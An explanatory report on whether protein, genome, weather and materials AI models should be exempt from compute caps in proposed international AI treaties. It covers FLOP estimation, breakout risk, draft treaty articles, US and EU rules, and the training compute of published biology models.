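# Scientific AI models as an exemption from compute caps, and whether they would keep large training teams in practice

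## What are scientific foundation models, and why might a compute cap exempt them?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train a single AI model. Researchers have proposed such caps as part of an international halt on increasingly capable AI. Some of these proposals include an exemption, also called a carve-out, for models built for science, such as models of proteins, genomes, weather and materials. Few people want to give up better drugs or storm warnings. But a large scientific model trains on the same chips as a large chatbot and needs some of the same engineers, so a wide exemption could preserve clusters and teams that the cap would otherwise idle.

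A scientific foundation model, in the broad sense, is any large model that developers train on scientific data and then reuse for many tasks in that field. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that a model learn without labels by reconstructing its data, handle a wide range of tasks, and improve as the model and its data grow. Some well-known scientific models don't fit this narrower definition well because their developers trained them mainly on labeled data. The difference matters little for a compute cap, which limits operations regardless of the training objective.

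### Four model families

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes in the amino-acid sequence, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, so drug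 designers care about predicting how the two fit together.

Evo is a family of genome models from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. It predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. The institute trained the second version, Evo 2, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Researchers can use the model to judge mutations. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reported that it was over 90% accurate at separating harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from potentially dangerous ones. Researchers can also use it to write new DNA, such as a genetic switch that would turn on a gene therapy only in liver cells.

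GraphCast forecasts the weather from two snapshots of the global atmosphere taken six hours apart, on a grid with points roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. It predicts the next snapshot, then feeds that prediction back in to predict the one after. Forty of these steps give a ten-day forecast, in under a minute on one chip. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, found it more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures, and better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones.

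GNoME, a Google DeepMind model, predicts a crystal's energy from its structure or just its chemical formula. The energy indicates whether the crystal would be stable or tend to break down into other materials. The developers used GNoME to screen a huge number of candidates, checked the promising ones with slower quantum-mechanical calculations, and retrained the model on the results. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 381,000 new stable crystals after six rounds, including 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which battery makers want. The predictions come from computation, but other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures the project found.

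### The size of a training run

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The computer passes a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to that error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. The size of the run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, and there are two common ways to estimate it.

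One is to count the operations the model requires:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is one unit of data, such as a fragment of a word, an amino acid or a letter of DNA. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains the factor of six. The forward pass uses two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses about twice as many, which adds four.

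The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a run achieves. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%.

If a hypothetical laboratory trains a protein language model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion amino acids, the first formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11), or 9 × 10^21 FLOP. If the laboratory uses 64 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the second formula gives the same total after about 4.1 days.

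An outside inspector who knew only that 64 chips had run for 4.1 days would be less sure. The total would be 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^22 at 50%. That difference could matter legally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty that would require official approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, a threshold within the inspector's range. Arithmetic precision also complicates the estimate. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

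The first formula suits Evo reasonably well, because a genome model processes a string of tokens as a text model does. It is less accurate for some other scientific models, such as GraphCast, because it assumes that the computer uses each parameter once per token. GraphCast has only 36.7 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, but it applies the same parameters repeatedly across a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe. Counting one snapshot of the weather as one token would therefore underestimate the computation by a factor of tens of thousands.

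AlphaFold 2 departs from the rule in another way. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a protein of 400 amino acids has 160,000 entries, and it updates each entry using other entries that form a triangle with it. Doubling the protein's length doubles the number of tokens but multiplies the number of triangles by eight. The model also passes its output back through the same modules several times, which adds operations but no parameters.

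Epoch AI recommends counting a network's connections instead of its parameters, which deals with much of the parameter reuse. It generally prefers counting operations to the hardware method, which requires a guess about utilisation. For a treaty that covers science, the hardware method is probably the better choice. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that this method does not depend on the model's architecture. An inspector can check chips and hours without understanding how a weather model works.

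### What a cap is for

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and measuring them afterwards may be too late. They use computation as a proxy because, for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of unrelated tasks), larger runs have tended to produce more capable systems.

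A cap also has to hold up against a government that decides to abandon it. Arms-control specialists call this breakout, and breakout time is how long the departing party would need to reach the forbidden capability. A longer breakout time gives others more chance to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rely on monitoring the chips instead, because dismantling them would stop people from using existing AI systems.

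Leaving the chips in place makes breakout much faster. Even a country that had to build a new data centre might not need long, because the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Shorter breakout times also make a treaty harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI pause, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the time the breakout would take. In the main example, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that faster breakouts require more monitoring.

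Hardware is only part of the delay, because someone has to know how to use it. Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* uses a distinction from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two scholars of nuclear weapons, between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can write down and copy explicit knowledge, but they have not put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps cannot, so it passes mainly from person to person. The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated its importance. They expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent.

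Frontier AI may have a similar bottleneck. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget. If what those people know is largely tacit, it should fade when they stop using it, and breakout time would grow during a halt without any action by inspectors. If most of it is recorded in code and technical reports, idling the teams would achieve much less. The comparison with the bomb is imperfect because a training program, unlike a machinist's skill, is a file that anyone with access can copy.

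### The case for exempting science, and the worry about it

The simplest argument for an exemption is the benefit of better predictions of how drugs bind, earlier warning of cyclones and new battery materials. A halt that might last decades would delay any further gains from larger models in these areas.

Supporters can also point out that these models have narrow abilities. GraphCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere. It cannot write software or carry out AI research, and a larger version trained on more weather data would presumably just forecast better. If the cap is meant to prevent systems that outperform people at everything, there is little reason to apply it to a weather model. The argument is weaker for biology, where a model can be narrow and still dangerous. Evo 2's developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Still,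 rules on biological data and access would address that danger better than a cap on computation.

Legislators would also find it easier to ratify a halt that spares medical research than one that stops it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. Their draft explicitly encourages work on drug discovery, materials and climate.

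The worry is that an exemption could shorten breakout time. A treaty might ban general-purpose runs above 10^24 FLOP but allow a genome model of 10^25. Training that model would take about 3,000 H100s a little over three months at 40% utilisation, with staff who could keep them all working together. If the government then left the treaty, the laboratory could replace the DNA with text and start again. It would already have the data centre and the team, so the training run itself would take up much of the remaining breakout time. The scenario is plausible, since the Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on more than 2,000 H100s over several months, with help from Nvidia engineers and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who spent part of a sabbatical on it.

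Even without an exemption for scientific models, the chips would stay in use under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because it lets data centres go on running existing models. The fast links between the chips might not. Training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, and the draft would let inspectors slow them down so that a cluster could only run models. A cluster with permission to train large scientific models would have to keep its fast links.

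The engineers present a harder trade-off. They will work somewhere, and Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet nuclear researchers to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Exempt scientific projects could do the same for AI engineers, and inspectors could visit those projects. But the center was meant to keep experts from going to work for someone else. A compute cap must also guard against breakout by the government that employs them, and jobs that keep engineers' skills fresh increase that risk.

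How seriously to take the worry depends on three questions. First, how large are scientific training runs, and do any come near the limits a treaty would set? If they all fall well below those limits, science needs no exemption and the problem mostly disappears. Second, would the larger runs keep frontier engineers in practice, or does training a protein or weather model use different skills? Third, if some runs are near the limits and the skills do overlap, can a treaty restrict the exemption by size, data, staff or place so that it keeps most of the scientific benefit without shortening breakout time?

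## What do treaty drafts and existing laws already allow?

The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, contains two exemptions that scientists could use. The training exemption lets the treaty's technical staff approve runs above the compute cap, and anyone who wants to train a very large scientific model would need it. The research exemption leaves people free to study narrow applications of AI but does not lift the cap. Several other proposals make no provision for science, and the few national rules that mention scientific models were not written with a cap in mind.

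### Two exemptions in one draft

The draft treaty covers scientific models by default because it defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. That definition fits GraphCast and AlphaFold as well as chatbots. Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad, but they chose it because a treaty limited to language models might encourage researchers to race ahead with a new kind of system it didn't cover.

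This breadth matters because Article II requires governments to assume that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. A weather agency that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a forecasting model without permission would be in the same legal position as a rogue AI company. Article XII would allow other governments to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or an attack on the data centre.

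The agency could avoid this by getting permission under Article IV(4), the training exemption. The Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff that would run the treaty, may authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would otherwise need approval without one. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and either could veto a carve-out.

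The research exemption is in Article VIII, which restricts research on AI algorithms and chips. Scher and colleagues want those restrictions because better algorithms would make the cap less effective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. But the article exempts research on specific applications, provided it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This clause encourages work on drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

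This permission does not cover large training runs. Article VIII covers what people may study, publish, fund and teach, whereas Article IV bans "any training run" above the Strict Threshold, with exceptions only in its fourth paragraph. A university group could therefore invent a better genome model, test it in small runs and publish the design without asking anyone, but it would need an exception to train the model with 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, makes this easy to miss because it describes Article VIII as permitting narrow applications such as scientific discovery and doesn't repeat there that the cap still applies.

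The two articles also list different fields. Drug discovery could probably qualify for a carve-out as medical technology. Article VIII encourages materials science and climate modelling by name, but Article IV(4) does not list them, so researchers in those fields would have to persuade the director-general that their work belongs among the "other activities".

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits as Scher and colleagues' draft but would give no single government a veto over carve-outs. A carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, which means ten votes if all 15 members take part. The council includes the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. It's hard to tell which procedure would be stricter in practice. Under Scher and colleagues'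 version, a carve-out takes effect unless the United States or China objects, but each has a strong reason to object to a large new cluster in the other's territory.

Scientists who build on existing models would face a lower limit, because Scher and colleagues' draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which it bans above 10^23 FLOP. A laboratory that trained an existing genome model on new genomes could use only a tenth of the computation allowed for training one from scratch. Article IV(4) mentions the Strict Threshold and the band below it, but not the post-training limit, so it is unclear whether the technical body could waive that limit for science.

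### Getting approval for a smaller run

Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal but need approval. A group of British hospitals that wanted to train a model on patients' genomes with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore need approval, with no carve-out to ease the process.

Before starting a run, the group must report it to the technical body, with all of its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body can ask for further documents, and its staff may examine the data at the data centre or through a secure system that logs their access. They may refuse the run if they cannot see enough.

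Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing while physically present at the facility. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member country, so the hospitals would need Chinese and American consent to train a British medical model on British patients' data. To protect privacy, Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices and require the technical body to guard against copying. These protections are meant to cover health records and trade secrets. A drug company may still hesitate to show its unpublished protein structures to two foreign governments.

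The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Once training begins, the hospitals may make only minor changes that the technical body has approved in advance. The technical body can request copies of the model during training, pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, and require tests of the finished model.

The *Tentative Draft* sets out a much lighter procedure. The treaty agency also examines code and data, but the run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period repeatedly, although governments may appeal against excessive delays. The draft's article on training requires neither written consent from American and Chinese inspectors nor an approved list of techniques.

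The list of allowed methods could be the most awkward requirement for science. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. That makes sense for language models, but progress in biology has sometimes come from new designs, such as AlphaFold 2's updates to its table of amino-acid pairs. A team could legally invent something similar under the research exemption but could not train it above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list. A carve-out from the compute caps might not help, because the draft applies the list to every run above 10^22 FLOP, including exempt ones.

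The list of approved techniques would also do little to stop engineers from staying in practice. It would restrict new techniques, but it would presumably include standard ways of dividing a training run among thousands of chips, which a team would need if its government left the treaty.

Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now. Officials could also place auditors inside former AI research organisations and inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A protein laboratory could legally hire engineers from an AI company that had shut down, but it could expect officials to interview them or audit its work.

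### Treaty proposals without a science clause

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), has the same cap and no exemption. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that produces predictions from data, which plainly covers a weather model. One article commits governments to sharing the benefits of safe AI, but it doesn't allow anyone to exceed the cap to produce them.

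Miotti's draft would also require governments to ban the possession and use of systems above the limit, so a hospital could not keep running a genome model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using it. Miotti's lower threshold would cover more scientific models. The hypothetical protein model in the previous section, at 9 × 10^21 FLOP, falls just below the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval. Under Miotti's draft, its developer would have to show that it was following appropriate safeguards, which might include outside audits, risk assessments and predictions of dangerous abilities.

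Governments could raise the cap at annual review conferences, but that would raise it for chatbots too. The draft also lets countries regulate by other criteria, including the field an AI system works in. They could use this to add restrictions on biological models, for example, but not to exempt a weather model from the cap.

Some proposals exempt an institution instead of a subject. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them. Tolga Bilge, for example, proposed a joint international laboratory that would develop models above 10^23 FLOP, with an absolute ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory could choose to build a large genome model, but its purpose would be to develop advanced AI safely and study how to control it, so biologists might have to wait.

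Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" and reject an exemption for an international research institute. Their treaty has no exemption for science either, though one is less necessary because the treaty sets no fixed compute cap. Government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold, and developers above it would undergo audits of their models, security and management. Governments would stop a project only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable, so a protein model that passed could be any size.

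It is less clear whether a protein model would have to be audited at all. Scholefield and colleagues are concerned with general-purpose AI, but their recommended threshold applies to development above a given amount of computation and does not distinguish general from narrow models. They would let the institutes add other measures to the threshold, presumably including ones that exclude weather models or include smaller biological ones.

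Two papers build on Scher and colleagues' approach, but neither settles what scientists could do. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime with a compute threshold and restrictions on research that increases general-purpose AI capabilities. Most research on protein or weather models would not fall under that restriction. But the regime would also restrict research on distributed training, which spreads a run across separate sites and could let a scientific team pool the computers of several universities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce research bans and deliberately takes no position on which research governments should ban.

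### American and European rules

American policy briefly treated biological models more strictly than general-purpose ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, but the order did not limit the size of a training run.

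The officials who wrote the order were concerned that someone might use a biological model to design a pathogen, which wouldn't require an especially large training run. A treaty that relaxed its limits for biological models would therefore do the opposite of the order.

The order also required companies to report very large computing clusters, whatever they used them for. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That approach would suit a treaty meant to prevent breakout, because a cluster has the same capacity whether it is used to train on proteins or text.

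President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended both reporting requirements. Three days later he told officials to review what the government had done under it and to undo anything that held back American AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, addressed biological risk through measures that included screening synthetic DNA orders and testing leading AI models, but it did not bring back a compute threshold for biological models.

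California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, imposes safety and transparency duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for "generality of output". A weather model would almost certainly fall outside the law at any size, and a protein model probably would too.

A bill now before Congress also focuses on general ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes outlawing superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which no weather model does. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The effect of the pause is harder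 to predict, because it would depend on whether a very large genome model counted as advanced AI. That question may never arise, because the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption depends on purpose, so a company that sold its protein model to drug makers for commercial use might not qualify.

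Many scientific models would fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models anyway. Those rules cover models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The most capable of these have extra duties, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among them. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a simpler test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include those trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems. A forecasting model could therefore be far above the compute threshold and still fall outside the rules, because it can't generate language, or images or video from text.

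The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and are not binding; the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

In these laws, legislators have already found workable ways to separate narrow models from general ones, which is encouraging for anyone trying to write a scientific exemption. But misclassifying a model has much smaller consequences under these laws than it would under a compute cap. If a European developer wrongly classifies a model as narrow, regulators miss some documentation and safety work, whereas under a cap the same mistake could allow a frontier training run.

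### Gaps in the exemptions

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues leaves several important terms undefined. Its research ban and the exemption both depend on whether work advances "general cognitive capabilities", a phrase missing from the draft's 20 definitions. A division of the technical body would interpret the boundary between banned and exempt research, and could change it later. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposed treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI is difficult to distinguish from dangerous AI when checking compliance.

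The way FLOP are counted could also matter to scientists. The draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent, unless the raw total is higher, but does not give the conversion rate. Its measure of chip capacity counts one 32-bit operation as two 16-bit operations. If the same rate applied to the cap, a team that needed 32-bit precision would reach it after 5 × 10^23 operations. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other precisions, although developers now train most large models at lower precision.

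The training exemption has no upper limit on compute. Article IV(4) would let the technical body approve a run of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. It also does not restrict how many exempt runs a country may conduct, how long a cluster may keep its permission or who may work there. Approved projects could also increase the supply of chips. Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit chip production so that no country can stockpile chips for a breakout, but the limits should leave room for "modest expansion for approved applications".

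The draft offers some protection if a government leaves the treaty openly. The government must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the other members try to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. They could presumably insist on dismantling an exempt cluster, but the people who had run it would keep their experience. A government planning a breakout also might not give notice.

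The most serious gap is that the director-general does not have to consider whether a country training an exempt model might withdraw from the treaty. Article IV(4) requires a judgment that an activity is safe, which most readers would take to mean that the resulting model is unlikely to do harm. A weather model would pass easily, even if training it kept 10,000 chips and several hundred frontier engineers at work. Scher and colleagues address the risk of withdrawal elsewhere in the draft. Before one country can sell chip-making equipment to another, the Executive Council must assess the chance that the buyer will withdraw.

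## How large are the training runs for protein and genome models?

At least three published biology models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, which is the Strict Threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The largest, Evo 2, took a little over twice that. Most of the others are far smaller, and the draft would allow them, though some would need approval first.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Chips | Duration | FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
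|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 93 million | Known and predicted protein structures | 128 TPU v3 cores | About 11 days | 3 × 10^21 (est.) | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | — | Known and predicted structures | 256 A100s | About 20 days | 5.5 × 10^22 (est.) | Approval needed |
| ESMC 6B (2024) | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion tokens | — | — | 2.4 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
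| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 768 A100s | 163 days | 6 × 10^23 (est.) | Approval needed |
| ESM3 98B (2024) | 98 billion | 771 billion tokens | — | — | 1.07 × 10^24 (est.) | Banned without a carve-out |
| EDEN-28B (2026) | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion tokens | 1,008 H200s | 57 days (est.) | 1.95 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2 40B (2025) | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion tokens | 2,048 H100s | "Several months" | 2.25 × 10^24 (est.) | Banned without a carve-out |
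| ESMFold2 (2026) | 6.2 billion, mostly ESMC | Structures, on top of ESMC | — | — | — | Unclear |

"Est." marks a figure calculated from other published details. The estimates for the two AlphaFold models use the chips and training times given in Jumper et al. and Abramson et al., and assume 40% utilisation. EDEN's duration also assumes 40% utilisation.

ESM3, ESMC and xTrimoPGLM-100B are protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids in protein sequences. The start-up EvolutionaryScale built ESM3. ESMC now belongs to Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation co-founded by Priscilla Chan. Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap built xTrimoPGLM-100B. EDEN is a genome model from the biotech company Basecamp Research, which trained it mainly on the DNA of microbes and the viruses that infect them. The company then used EDEN to design antibiotics and gene-inserting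 enzymes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of a training run. EDEN has less than a third as many parameters as xTrimoPGLM-100B, but training it took about three times as much computation because its developers used nearly ten times as much data.

### Checking the published totals

The formula from the first section, 6 × parameters × tokens, provides a check on these figures. It works well for some models, but in three cases its result differs from a published total by enough to matter under a cap.

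The ESM3 figures come from a comparison of large models in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues that introduced Evo 2. For 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the listed total. Most likely, 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens, and the model saw many of them more than once. The listed total implies that it processed about 1.8 trillion tokens. A regulator who knew only the size of the dataset would have put ESM3 well below the Strict Threshold, but the run was 7% above it. Developers would therefore have to report how many tokens a model will process, including repeats.

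EDEN's total is also higher than the formula gives, though by less. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens give 1.6 × 10^24. The paper also reports 640,920 training steps of about 16.5 million tokens each, or 10.6 trillion tokens in all, which raises the estimate to 1.8 × 10^24. Some of the extra tokens arose because the developers cut the DNA into overlapping windows, so the model saw some letters twice. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from attention, the part of the model that compares each letter with earlier ones in the window. These comparisons take operations but use no parameters, so the formula doesn't count them.

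Basecamp's press release, carried by AAP as *Basecamp Research launches world-first AI models for programmable gene insertion*, calls the run comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class models". That is a reasonable description if the class includes DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a generous one if the benchmark is Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

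The published compute total for ESMC is wrong. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP for all three versions of the model, which have 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Each version processed 6.2 trillion tokens, so they can't all have used the same amount of computation. The listed figure roughly fits the smallest version. For the largest, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 2.37 × 10^23 in a copy of the model's documentation hosted by AlphaNeural. The figure in that copy is about 19 times the listed one, but both fall in the range where the draft treaty would require approval.

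ESMC also predates its latest release. Biohub (2026) presented it in May 2026 alongside ESMFold2, a new structure predictor. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, an interview from June 2026, Biohub's Sal Candido said the team had built ESMC about a year and a half earlier, so it isn't good evidence of how large protein runs were in 2026.

### The Evo 2 run

Evo 2 is the largest run in the table and one of the better documented. With rounded figures, the calculation is:

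6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Brixi and colleagues get 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP using the exact parameter count. The two stages of initial training they describe add up to 7.7 trillion tokens, but they list the total for those stages as 8.7 trillion. The number of training steps supports the higher figure. Even with the lower token count, the run would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, still twice the Strict Threshold.

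NVIDIA, which provided the computing platform, says that the largest Evo 2 model trained on 2,048 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run should have taken about a month:

2.25 × 10^24 ÷ (2,048 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

Arc Institute says the training run took "several months". If that means three months of continuous use, the chips averaged only 14% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision.

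Long DNA sequences account for some of the gap. Brixi and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out the length of the sequences the model reads at once. The developers began training Evo 2 with windows of 1,024 letters, then extended them in stages to about a million over the last 600 billion tokens. In an attention layer, the work per letter grows with the length of the window. If all 50 of Evo 2's layers had used attention, the long windows would have added roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, or ten days at 40% utilisation. The true figure must be lower, because the developers replaced much of the attention with convolutions, which need less computation on long sequences.

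Training the smaller Evo 2 models accounts for very little of the gap. The versions with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters together took about 10^23 FLOP, less than two days' work for the full cluster. The developers also used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the computation, which should have shortened the run and so makes the gap harder to explain.

The rest of the time probably went on lower utilisation, interruptions and experiments. Brixi and colleagues describe difficulty splitting the model across chips and keeping the chips busy, and they tested different data mixtures and several ways of lengthening the windows. The team may also have used fewer chips for some of the work. It published speed comparisons for a model of this size on 1,024 chips, which would have taken 64 days to complete the main run at 40% utilisation.

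Like Evo 2, xTrimoPGLM-100B trained slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, it trained on 768 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. The run would have taken about 73 days at 40% utilisation, but it took 163, which implies an average of 18%, again including any interruptions. Two runs are a small sample, but they suggest that the usual range of 30 to 50% may be too high for scientific projects.

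This matters to inspectors who estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. If they assumed 40% utilisation for three months on 2,048 H100s, they would estimate 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times what Evo 2 used. Overestimating is the safer mistake when enforcing a cap, but the gap also points to a loophole. A laboratory allowed three months of cluster time to train one model like Evo 2 could, with better engineering, finish in a month and use the other two months for something else. Inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

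### Why sequence models need more computation than structure predictors

The largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised models, such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI. The two types also differ in design and training data.

Data is probably the main reason for the gap in computation. Structure predictors learn from proteins whose shapes are already known, and determining a shape in the laboratory is slow. In early 2024, Epoch AI found that the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 213,000 experimentally determined entries and was growing by 6.5% a year. Protein language models need only sequences, which scientists can usually infer from DNA. Epoch AI counted roughly 7 billion sequences in public databases, about ten times as many as the leading models had used. Developers can therefore make good use of extra computation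 much more easily with sequences than with structures.

The two kinds of model also get information about evolution in different ways. AlphaFold's input includes the sequences of related proteins, which software finds by searching databases. Positions that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded protein, so these sequences contain strong clues about its shape. A language model usually receives one sequence at a time. It has to learn the patterns of thousands of protein families during training and store them in its parameters, so it needs many more parameters and examples.

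ESM3 has about a thousand times as many parameters as AlphaFold 2 but took only about 360 times as much computation to train. This is because AlphaFold 2 uses far more computation per parameter, mostly to update its table of amino-acid pairs.

Predicted structures could narrow the difference. Public databases already contain hundreds of millions of them, and AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on its own predictions. But a model trained on predictions may learn their mistakes, so predictions can't fully replace experiments.

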